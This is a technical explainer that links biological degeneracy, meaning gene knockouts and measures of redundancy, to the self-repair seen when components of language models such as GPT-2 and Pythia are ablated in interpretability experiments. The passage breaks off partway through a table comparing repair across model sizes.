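# Biological degeneracy and self-repair in neural networks

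## What degeneracy means in biology and how it differs from redundancy

In biology, degeneracy is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, whereas redundancy means that identical elements perform it. For example, two identical pumps in a basement are redundant, while a pump and a gravity drain are degenerate. Either the pump or the drain can keep the floor dry, but only the drain works in a power cut and only the pump can lift water up to the street. The biological term does not imply decline, and it differs from the physics term, which refers to distinct states with the same energy. The idea also matters for trained language models, because when one loses a part, its other parts often make up for much of the loss.

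Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally gave the concept its standard form in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001). Biologists already used the word for the genetic code and the immune system, but Edelman and Gally argued that the property occurs at every level of life, from genes through cells and nervous systems to behaviour. Under their definition, degenerate elements may produce the same output in one context and different outputs in another, whereas identical elements produce the same output as each other in every context.

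The genetic code illustrates both halves of the definition. Cells read genes three letters at a time, and 61 of the 64 possible triplets specify just twenty amino acids, so most amino acids have more than one triplet. Leucine has six, including UUA and CUU, which do the same job when a cell builds a protein. But mutations can affect them differently. Changing one letter can turn UUA into UAA, a stop signal that cuts the protein short, while no single-letter change to CUU produces a stop signal. Similarly, many antibodies of different shapes can bind the same foreign molecule, but each also binds other molecules that the rest do not.

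Whole pathways can also be degenerate. Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives the example of glycolysis and the pentose phosphate pathway, two chemical routes by which cells can break down glucose. Each can substitute for the other if necessary, although their total effects on the cell differ. He also describes the adhesins, a family of yeast proteins that normally have separate roles in development but can fill one another's roles when the cell makes them in different amounts.

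### The evidence from deleted genes

One way to look for spare capacity is to remove a part and see whether anything changes. Geneticists do this with knockouts, in which they disable one gene and raise the organism without it. In the figures Edelman and Gally collected, up to 30% of knockouts had little or no visible effect. In yeast, where growth rate is a finer measure than appearance, fewer than half of more than 500 single-gene deletions slowed growth.

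One example of degeneracy comes from the fruit fly. Fasciclin I is a protein on the surface of certain nerve fibres that helps them stick together. The Abelson kinase is an enzyme inside the cell that switches other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate to them. The two proteins do not resemble each other in structure. Elkins and colleagues (1990), in *Genetic analysis of a Drosophila neural cell adhesion molecule*, found that flies without fasciclin I survive, and that losing either protein alone causes no gross defect in the nervous system. Embryos without both have major defects. Nerve fibres that should cross from one side of the body to the other stray from their normal paths, and the damage is worst in the crossing tracts, where both proteins are normally present.

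A geneticist who had run only the single knockouts would have concluded that neither gene mattered much to the wiring of the fly. Neuroscientists see the same pattern in brain damage, where two lesions together can do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) explains it by degeneracy, the mapping of many structures onto one function. The fly result leaves some doubt, because "no gross defect" could still mean a slight one, and two slight weaknesses could add up to a collapse without either protein ever doing the other's job. The double knockout establishes only that the two proteins contribute to the same outcome and that the embryo can usually do without one of them.

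A healthy mutant is even weaker evidence, because several things could explain it. The missing gene may have a near-copy elsewhere in the genome. Unrelated genes may change their activity to compensate for its loss. Or the organism may need the gene only for a task that the laboratory never tested.

Studies of yeast tried to measure how much each of these explanations contributes. Andreas Wagner's *Robustness against mutations in genetic networks of yeast* (2000) attributed robustness to interactions among unrelated genes and gave duplicate genes almost no role. *Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations* (2003), by Gu and colleagues, used growth data for a nearly complete set of yeast gene deletions and found a larger role for duplicates. Yeast tolerated the loss of a gene more often if the gene had a duplicate, and the more similar the two copies were, the more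 often it did. Gu and colleagues estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no visible effect.

Papp, Pál and Hurst then examined the third explanation in *Metabolic network analysis of the causes and evolution of enzyme dispensability in yeast* (2004). They simulated yeast metabolism under many diets to find when each seemingly dispensable gene would matter. Between 37% and 68% of these genes mattered under conditions that laboratories had not tried. Duplicate genes explained the dispensability of 15–28%, and rerouting through the metabolic network explained only 4–17%.

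These figures weaken the knockout argument, because much of the apparent compensation in a raw deletion count may only reflect genes that are unused in an easy environment. But the simulation covered only metabolism, so it could not detect compensation through gene regulation or signalling, the kind seen in the fly case. Six years later, Whitacre surveyed the evidence and still attributed a large share of biological robustness to what he calls distributed robustness, in which many unlike parts share the burden, rather than to pure redundancy. He called degeneracy's total contribution "unknown", which seems about right.

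Some duplicate genes are degenerate rather than redundant. Two fresh copies of a gene are identical, but they rarely stay that way. Usually one copy decays, because natural selection only weakly preserves a spare that the organism hardly ever needs. A pair that survives has typically diverged, either by dividing the original functions between the copies or by one copy acquiring a new function. A diverged pair that can still cover for each other is degenerate in Edelman and Gally's sense, so part of the duplicates' share should count as degeneracy. Some overlapping copies, however, have lasted far longer than this account predicts. Kafri, Springer and Pilpel (2009), in *Genetic Redundancy*, take this stability as a sign that such pairs are more than leftovers of old duplications, and propose that feedback between the copies is itself useful to the cell.

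### Why evolution would produce it

Edelman and Gally argued that natural selection both requires degeneracy and inevitably produces it. Selection needs a population of organisms that differ genetically and still survive. If each function depended on exactly one structure, almost any change to a structure would be fatal, leaving almost no surviving variants to select from. Selection also produces degeneracy because it acts on how well the whole organism does and doesn't restrict each part to one job. A protein that happens to help with a second task can keep doing so, and over time functions come to overlap even though no part was designed as a backup.

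By contrast, engineers give each component a single job, remove interactions that the job does not require, and add spares for safety, such as a second pump or a third flight computer. Whitacre, who develops this contrast, points out that this approach keeps cause and effect easy to trace. However, a spare can replace only a component of the same kind. When components' capabilities partly overlap, spare capacity at one job can relieve a shortage at another. Suppose part A can do jobs 1 and 2, and part B can do jobs 2 and 3. If there is a surplus at job 1 and a shortage at job 3, A can take over job 2 and free B for job 3.

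Whitacre also reports simulations in which systems of redundant proteins withstood mutation well but could reach very few new forms. Replacing these with degenerate proteins, while keeping the sum of protein functions constant, produced systems that were both very robust and able to reach many new forms. He suggests that degeneracy may be a precondition of evolvability. The models are abstract, and they show that the mechanism can work but not that it drove the history of life. The more modest part of Edelman and Gally's thesis, that an unplanned process of selection tends to produce overlapping functions, has firmer support because it depends on little more than the observation that parts have side effects.

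### Putting a number on it

In *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999), Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a way to calculate both properties. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Mutual information is symmetrical and does not distinguish cause from effect, so they injected random noise into chosen elements of a network and measured how much of it reached the output.

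Take a system $X$ of $n$ elements with an output $O$. Redundancy is the information that the single elements carry about the output, added up, minus the information that the whole carries:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{n} MI(X_j;O) - MI(X;O)$$

Degeneracy compares groups of every size with a straight line. If information grew in proportion to the number of elements, a group of $k$ would carry $k/n$ of the total. The measure takes the average information carried by groups of size $k$, subtracts that share, and sums over all sizes:

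$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left( \langle MI(X^k;O) \rangle - \frac{k}{n}\, MI(X;O) \right)$$

A system of two elements is enough to show how these measures behave, ignoring noise and using plain mutual information. Suppose both elements are copies of one random bit, and the output is that bit. Each copy alone carries 1 bit about the output, and so does the pair, so redundancy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Degeneracy is 0.5, because single elements carry 1 bit on average, half a bit more than expected, and the full pair contributes nothing. The table adds a case in which the output consists of two independent bits, and one in which it is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1.

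| System | Each element alone | Both together | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two independent bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | −1 | −0.5 |

Redundancy is negative for the exclusive-or because neither input bit alone gives any information about the output. The redundancy figure is the information the elements share minus the information available only when they are combined, so it can be zero even when both are substantial.

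Exact copies, shown in the first row, are the textbook case of redundancy, yet their degeneracy score is above zero. With two elements, the degeneracy score is always half the redundancy score, so it adds no information. Paclet and Duprat (2026) write in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* that a fully redundant system is not degenerate because the overlap within small groups cancels the overlap of the whole. The cancellation cannot be complete, since a group of one has nothing to overlap with.

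A positive degeneracy score does not by itself establish that a system's elements differ, even when the system has three. Three copies of one bit score 1 for degeneracy. So does a system made of two independent bits and a third element that holds their exclusive-or, if the output reports the two bits. No two elements in this second system are copies, but any two are enough to recover the output, so the system can lose any one of them. Redundancy does distinguish the two systems, with a score of 2 for the copies and 1 for the mixed system. In larger networks, using both measures together can be informative. Tononi and colleagues found high redundancy and low degeneracy in a fully interconnected network, whose units all influenced the output in the same way.

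The measures are also hard to use in practice. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, note that a network of 100 elements can be split in two in more than $10^{30}$ ways, far too many to average over, and that the redundancy measure does not identify the redundant elements. Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022), in *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, applied the degeneracy measure to small networks of on-off switches and found that cutting connections raised the score. They suspected that this was because isolated switches froze in one state. When they gave every switch a small chance of flipping at random, the score fell with each cut, as it should.

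### Three conditions for calling a system degenerate

If the number is not enough to distinguish degeneracy from redundancy, researchers need to run an experiment. Paclet and Duprat, who study the control of movement, set three conditions for it. Researchers must find several solutions that produce the same behaviour, describe how each is organised internally, and test the solutions in contexts they were not selected for.

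The last condition matters most. Paclet and Duprat observe that almost everything in living tissue differs from everything else if one looks closely enough (no two pools of motor neurons are the same), so a difference in structure is not enough to establish degeneracy. Interchangeable elements succeed and fail at the same tasks, while degenerate elements perform differently on at least some, so a researcher who tests only the original task cannot tell which kind is present. For example, surgeons could cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, without apparent effect on behaviour. The operation was considered harmless for years, until experimenters tested each half of the brain separately and found clear deficits.

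Meeting all three conditions is hard. Prinz and colleagues (2004) simulated about twenty million versions of a small rhythm-making circuit from the crab and lobster family. Roughly 2% met all fifteen criteria for a lifelike rhythm, and the strengths of their connections spanned two orders of magnitude. But each circuit ran under a single condition, so the study did not show whether they would stay equivalent under strain. Powell and colleagues (2021) studied another crab circuit, which controls the teeth in the animal's stomach. They could start its rhythm either by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide, and the two rhythms were comparable. When they added a hormone, which acted on the same current in the same neuron in both cases, the rhythms diverged, so the mechanisms behind them had to differ. When they stimulated a sensory nerve instead, both versions responded alike.

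Paclet and Duprat conclude from the crab example that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation, so a claim about degeneracy means little unless it specifies all three. Parts that agree under one perturbation may therefore still diverge under another, and a single divergence is enough to show that they aren't interchangeable.

### Transformers and ablation

An artificial network suits this kind of test because an experimenter can read every internal value, remove any part and run the same input again. Most current language models are transformers, a type of artificial network. They receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and score every token in their vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions, and engineers don't assign functions to particular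 parts.

At each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 numbers. It begins as an encoding of the token, and each component then reads the current list, computes an output and adds it to the list. A component can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding something that cancels it.

Here, "component" means an attention head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. An attention head brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons, each of which adds a fixed pattern of numbers with a strength that depends on the input. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and an MLP layer of 3,072 neurons. All the heads share one design but learn different weights,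 so whether two of them count as structurally different depends on the level of detail at which they are compared, as it does with motor neurons.

After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and converts it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a competing one. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the margin could be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

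Ablation is the neural-network counterpart of a gene knockout. To remove the information a component provides, the researcher replaces its output with zero, its average output over many texts, or its output on another text, then observes how the logits change. Later components may never receive zero in normal operation, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. An average keeps the component's usual level and removes only what was specific to the current text. An output from another text is realistic, but it brings in information that may point to a wrong answer.

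Researchers try to isolate a circuit, a subset of components and connections that they say carries out a given behaviour. They often do this by ablating components one by one and keeping those whose loss impairs the behaviour. This method would have missed both fasciclin I and the Abelson kinase in the fly.

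## How a language model makes up for a removed part

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first clear case of repair while searching for a circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they traced how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

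A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out roughly this procedure. Some detect the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads steer later heads' attention away from it. Three name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises its logit. Two negative heads in the last two layers attend to the same name and lower its logit.

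To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name is right. The margin fell by only 5%. Heads that had contributed little before the ablation now supplied most of the margin, and the researchers called eight of them backup heads.

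In the intact model, four of the eight heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the repeated name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that these eight are easy to miss because they rank near the bottom for importance when researchers ablate heads one at a time. They rank near the top once the name movers are gone. The double knockout of the fly genes likewise revealed what single knockouts had not.

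The negative heads also changed after the ablation. They pushed the right name down less, and one of them, 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), even pushed it up. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained this change in *Copy Suppression*. Head 10.7 lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers already predict, if the word has appeared before in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict a second "love", and pushing it down helps "war". On the IOI task, the name movers' prediction triggers this suppression, so removing the name movers removes the trigger. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair that McDougall and colleagues measured in later attention heads. The loss was therefore only 5% at least partly because backup heads contributed more and negative heads subtracted less.

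### Direct and total effect

Measuring repair requires a prediction of what the removal should have cost. The residual stream makes one available, because the components' outputs simply add up. Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be those outputs at the last position of the text, counting the initial encoding of the token as one of them. Let $w$ be the direction in the residual stream that the model converts into the right answer's logit, and let $S$ be the scale factor by which it divides the stream beforehand. Leaving constants aside,

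$$\text{logit} = \frac{w \cdot (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n)}{S}$$

The direct effect of component $i$ is its own term in this sum:

$$DE_i = \frac{w \cdot c_i}{S}$$

The total effect comes from an experiment. The researcher ablates the component, lets the model recompute everything after it, and compares the logits:

$$TE_i = \text{logit}_{\text{ablated}} - \text{logit}_{\text{intact}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the answer's logit and nothing else responds to its removal, the logit should fall by 0.5. One would expect the actual drop to be at least that large, because ablation may also damage later components that rely on the head's output. If the logit falls by less, something later in the model must have changed in the answer's favour.

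### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested this expectation on a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). They ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer's direct effect.

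To locate the source of the repair, the researchers measured each later layer's direct effect before and after the ablation. In their examples, removing one attention layer caused a single later attention layer to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLP layers, which tended to push the leading token down in the intact model, did so less once the attention layer that promoted it was removed.

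Two toy functions separate these responses. Suppose a component outputs $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and a later component responds with $f(x,u)$, so that the final output is

$$y = x + f(x,u)$$

In the erasure case, $f = -x$. With $u = 2$, the intact model gives 2 − 2 = 0, and setting $x$ to zero gives 0 − 0 = 0. In the case McGrath and colleagues call self-repair, $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, so the intact model gives 2 + 0 = 2 and the ablated one gives 0 + 2 = 2. In both cases, the first component has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of zero. But under self-repair its output reaches the answer in the intact model and is replaced by a substitute after ablation, whereas under erasure its output never reaches the answer.

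Real layers cancel only part of what an earlier component adds. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair in the broad sense, which is the part of a component's direct effect that is restored by changes elsewhere in the model.

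In the Chinchilla model, compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes across prompts. This figure measures how predictable the repair was, not how complete. At middle layers, the later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Nearly all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers that pushed the answer down less, so the 92% mostly describes suppression release. Attention layers contributed more when the ablation came earlier in the network.

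### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, on ordinary text of the kind used for training. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

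$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the total effect and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Its replacement output usually contributes almost nothing to the right answer, so $\Delta DE$ is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head had supplied.

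Many heads in the later layers of every model showed repair. Rushing and Nanda call it imperfect because removing a head still left a small but noticeable loss, averaged over ordinary text. They call it noisy because the amount restored varied too widely to fit a rule such as "the model restores 70% of every late head." For the same head, the later layers might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, so that the model did better without the head. Some heads had a substantial direct effect that was not clearly related to the loss from removing them.

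Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms of self-repair and concluded that it probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that the repairing parts already oppose the ablated part in the intact model and do not switch on when it is removed.

### Repair by normalisation

They also found repair after ablating heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, even though no later attention head or MLP receives those heads' outputs. The attention heads and MLP in each layer of this model run in parallel, so even the last MLP does not receive them. The repair can therefore only come from a change in the scale factor $S$.

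$S$ is proportional to the length of the residual stream, treated as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. A head that strongly promotes the right answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, because other components are promoting that answer too. Removing the head shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

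$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale restores 0.19, more than a third of the direct effect, without any other component taking over the head's function.

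The type of ablation affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on about 99% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

Across models, they estimate that this kind of repair makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they call directional. They calculated the repair on each token as a share of the direct effect, limited that share to between 0 and 100%, and averaged the results. The limits prevent absurd percentages on tokens with a tiny direct effect, but an average of 30% could then mean either a moderate repair on most tokens or a repair larger than the direct effect on 30% of them and none on the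 rest.

Later measurements of normalisation's contribution are lower. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in models judging statements true or false. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL on the IOI task, and normalisation never restored more than 0.21 logits.

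Part of the gap may come from the choice of measure, since both of these studies tracked a margin, while Rushing and Nanda tracked a single logit. Rescaling raises the logit of a strong competitor along with that of the right answer. If a competing token in the example above has a logit of 8 that the head does not affect, removing the head reduces the answer's margin over it from 2 to 1.5 without rescaling, or to 1.53 with rescaling. Normalisation therefore adds 0.19 to the answer's logit but only 0.03 to its margin.

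### Neurons that stop erasing

The other mechanism is suppression release, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. McGrath and colleagues had seen it in whole MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer and, on the tokens where that layer repaired most, identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron had usually been lowering the right answer's score, and it lowered the score less after the ablation. The layer as a whole had been raising the score, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden this neuron's effect.

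A few neurons can account for much of the repair. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet on more than 40% of the tokens examined, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of the ablated head's direct effect. The neurons that contribute most change from prompt to prompt. When one head was ablated in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

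The sparse neurons are also only part of the layer's response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the layer's neurons barely respond to the ablation. Many of the others change slightly, some in favor of the answer and some against it, and these changes largely cancel out.

### Why self-repair might arise

A model in normal use never loses a head, so it is not obvious why training would prepare it for the loss. McGrath and colleagues remark that the capacity to compensate looks like a waste of parameters. The explanation may differ by mechanism. Normalisation repair follows from the arithmetic of scaling. Explaining suppression release requires knowing why a model would learn to push down its own predictions, and explaining backup heads requires knowing why several heads would learn overlapping jobs.

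Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as an explanation for this repair. Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them, which would make backups directly useful during training. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still repaired itself, so dropout is not necessary. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. Dropout could still strengthen repair in models that use it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of one name mover grew as GPT-2 small was trained further on the IOI task, and gives dropout and a growing number of backup heads as a possible reason, but nobody has isolated dropout's contribution.

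McGrath and colleagues conjectured instead that training updates occasionally break a component, and that this favours models with backups because they keep their performance. The breaks would act as a natural form of dropout that no engineer imposed. Tigges (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that the heads performing a function can change during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. Such turnover would make overlapping heads useful, but it is not evidence that sudden failures occur often enough to produce them. McGrath and colleagues present their conjecture as still to be tested.

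#### Layers that correct a running guess

Another explanation is the iterative inference hypothesis, which *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) traces to work on earlier kinds of network in 2017 and 2018. It holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the final answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Rushing and Nanda describe how this could produce backups. In their account, an early component writes a signal that a name is needed. The first head able to supply a name does so, and its output also signals that the task is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the original signal remains, and a later head with the same ability supplies the name. The repair comes from overlapping abilities rather than dedicated spares, much as Edelman and Gally argued for organisms.

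The backup heads also move names in the intact model on other text, so they don't do this only when a part has been removed. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began moving names. In GPT-2 medium, they also found a head that wrote less the more of its own output they added to its input. This is what one would expect if the output signals that the work is already done.

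In smaller Pythia models, Gupta and colleagues found that the right name's lead on the IOI task rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. Over training, the strength of suppression in later layers broadly followed the size of this overshoot. Later layers may therefore learn suppression to reduce overconfidence, though the researchers observed suppression and overshoot developing together and did not manipulate either.

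*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that layers correct one another. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had just written, on ordinary text and with no ablation. When the researchers amplified a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. Models learn this correction during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and visible by 21%. It was also absent from GPT-2, the family in which Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads, so self-repair cannot depend on this form of correction. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the compensation they saw when they removed a layer's output may be a separate process.

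Other evidence counts against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda informally observed no repair of previous-token heads, which pass along information about the preceding token, or of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Some circuits also need their parts in a fixed order. Name movers can pick the right name only after the S-inhibition heads have acted, which is hard to describe as successive improvements to one guess. Some heads even wrote more, not less, when they received their own output. The hypothesis probably describes only some heads. *Is One Layer Enough?* lists self-repair as evidence for the hypothesis, but self-repair can't support it much if the hypothesis is then used to explain self-repair.

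#### Side effects of the experiment

Some repair may have no purpose. An ablated model can enter internal states that no real input would produce, and training never shaped its behaviour in those states. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that the models had learned to repair themselves, but changed their minds about part of the repair when they found the normalisation effect. They suspect that other instances are equally uninteresting.

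This explanation works best when the ablation is crude. Setting a head's output to zero can sharply reduce the norm of the residual stream, and for one last-layer head of Pythia-160M this sometimes raised the right answer's logit even though the head had been supporting that answer. The explanation works less well for the backup heads. There is no particular reason an unfamiliar state would make the model favour "Mary" over "John", and these heads also copy names on other text when nothing has been ablated.

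## Whether the repairing parts switch on, and how much protection they give

To find out how much each kind of repair contributes, Gupta and colleagues divided the effect of damage into parts that add up exactly. They used the IOI task and damaged retrieval heads, their name for the heads that copy the right name to the output. Their accounting identity is

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The deficit $D$ is how much the damaged heads' direct contribution to the margin falls, and the harm $H$ is how much the margin actually falls. $R$ is suppression release from copy-suppression heads, $B$ is the net change in what all the other heads and MLP layers contribute, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation. A negative $R$, $B$ or $N$ adds to the harm. Gupta and colleagues call $B$ the backup response, but it also includes changes outside the backup heads, such as an MLP neuron that stops erasing the answer.

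Copy-suppression heads, such as head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, lower the logit of a word that earlier layers predict and that has already appeared in the text. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything head 10.7 does except this suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on predictions over ordinary web text. The head therefore suppresses routinely, and release, in which a head subtracts less, can restore roughly no more than the head was subtracting before.

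In GPT-2 XL, the copy-suppression heads subtract 0.41 logits from the margin when the model is intact. Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Suppression release supplied 0.32 of this, out of a possible 0.41. The backup response supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. When they ablated twenty or more heads, the backup response was at least twice as large as the suppression release.

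### Threshold or proportional response

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a later unit responds to an earlier one all the time and with a fixed strength, rather than staying idle until the earlier one fails, as the word "backup" suggests. An ablation only changes the signal the later unit responds to. An ordinary ablation can't test this claim, because it compares just two states, signal present and signal absent, and a switch-like response and a linear one can both fit any two points.

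They therefore varied the signal in steps. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged statements true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. If such a neuron has the value $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, the dose $\lambda$ sets it to

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

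Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. A dose of 1 leaves it at 6, a dose of 0 sets it to 4, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, its value on the false statement. Replacing its output with zero, a standard ablation, is equivalent to a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles it instead of removing it as intended.

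At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict. They propose that this contribution follows

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

where $b$ is a fixed baseline and $\gamma$ a fixed slope. Take a unit with a baseline of 0.1 and a slope of −0.3. In the intact model it contributes 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so it works against the right verdict. At a dose of 0.5 it contributes −0.05, at 0 it contributes 0.1, and at −1 it contributes 0.4. A researcher who saw only the first and last figures might conclude that the unit had come to the rescue. A unit with a switch would instead stay near −0.2 until the signal fell past some level, then jump.

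Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units, of which 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. They call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the held-out doses of 0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth but weaker evidence that it is straight, because a curve and straight segments between neighbouring measured points both predicted the held-out values better than the fitted line did, and the responses levelled off past a dose of −1. Each measurement is also an average over hundreds of statement pairs, so a unit that switched abruptly at a different dose for each pair could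 still produce a nearly straight average. The results are therefore mainly evidence against a single threshold that holds for every prompt.

Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied true-or-false judgement, but as a check on a second task they varied the signal from two name movers in GPT-2 small and measured the responses of ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of those were backup heads. The suppressing head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, about seven times as steep as that of any other head. Two heads barely responded. The last, the other suppressing head, had a curved response that became straight once they also controlled head 10.7, which passes it much of the signal.

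Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the intact model. That describes head 10.7 well, but it doesn't follow for the backup heads, because a negative slope doesn't show whether a head's contribution is positive or negative in the intact model. A head with a baseline of 0.3 and a slope of −0.1 contributes 0.2 in the intact model, 0.3 when the signal is gone and 0.4 when it is reversed, so it helps before the damage and helps more afterwards. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports this pattern in GPT-2 small, where the eight backup heads together already add 0.57 logits to the margin in the intact model and add 1.68 once the three name movers are gone. Their response grows as more of the name movers are removed. Whether that response has a threshold is still disputed, but the evidence so far favours a graded one.

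It is less clear how the backup heads detect the loss. McDougall and colleagues found from the weights of GPT-2 small that the backup heads attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, while the negative heads attend more. This suggests that the name movers inhibit the backup heads. But when Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from the backup heads alone in Pythia models, the backup heads hardly responded. The copy-suppression heads did respond to the same treatment. At least in Pythia, the backup heads seem to react to changes that reach them through other components, so a slope measured for such a head would summarise a chain of effects.

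### Less protection in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, which suit the comparison because they share the same training data in the same order. For a deficit of 0.5 logits, the model with 410 million parameters produced about 0.55 logits of repair, so its margin ended slightly above where it started. In the model with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 logits of the deficit remained.

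A second comparison used new prompts and somewhat heavier damage. All figures in the table are in logits, and the columns for other heads and MLP layers together make up the backup response.

| Model | Deficit | Suppression release | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
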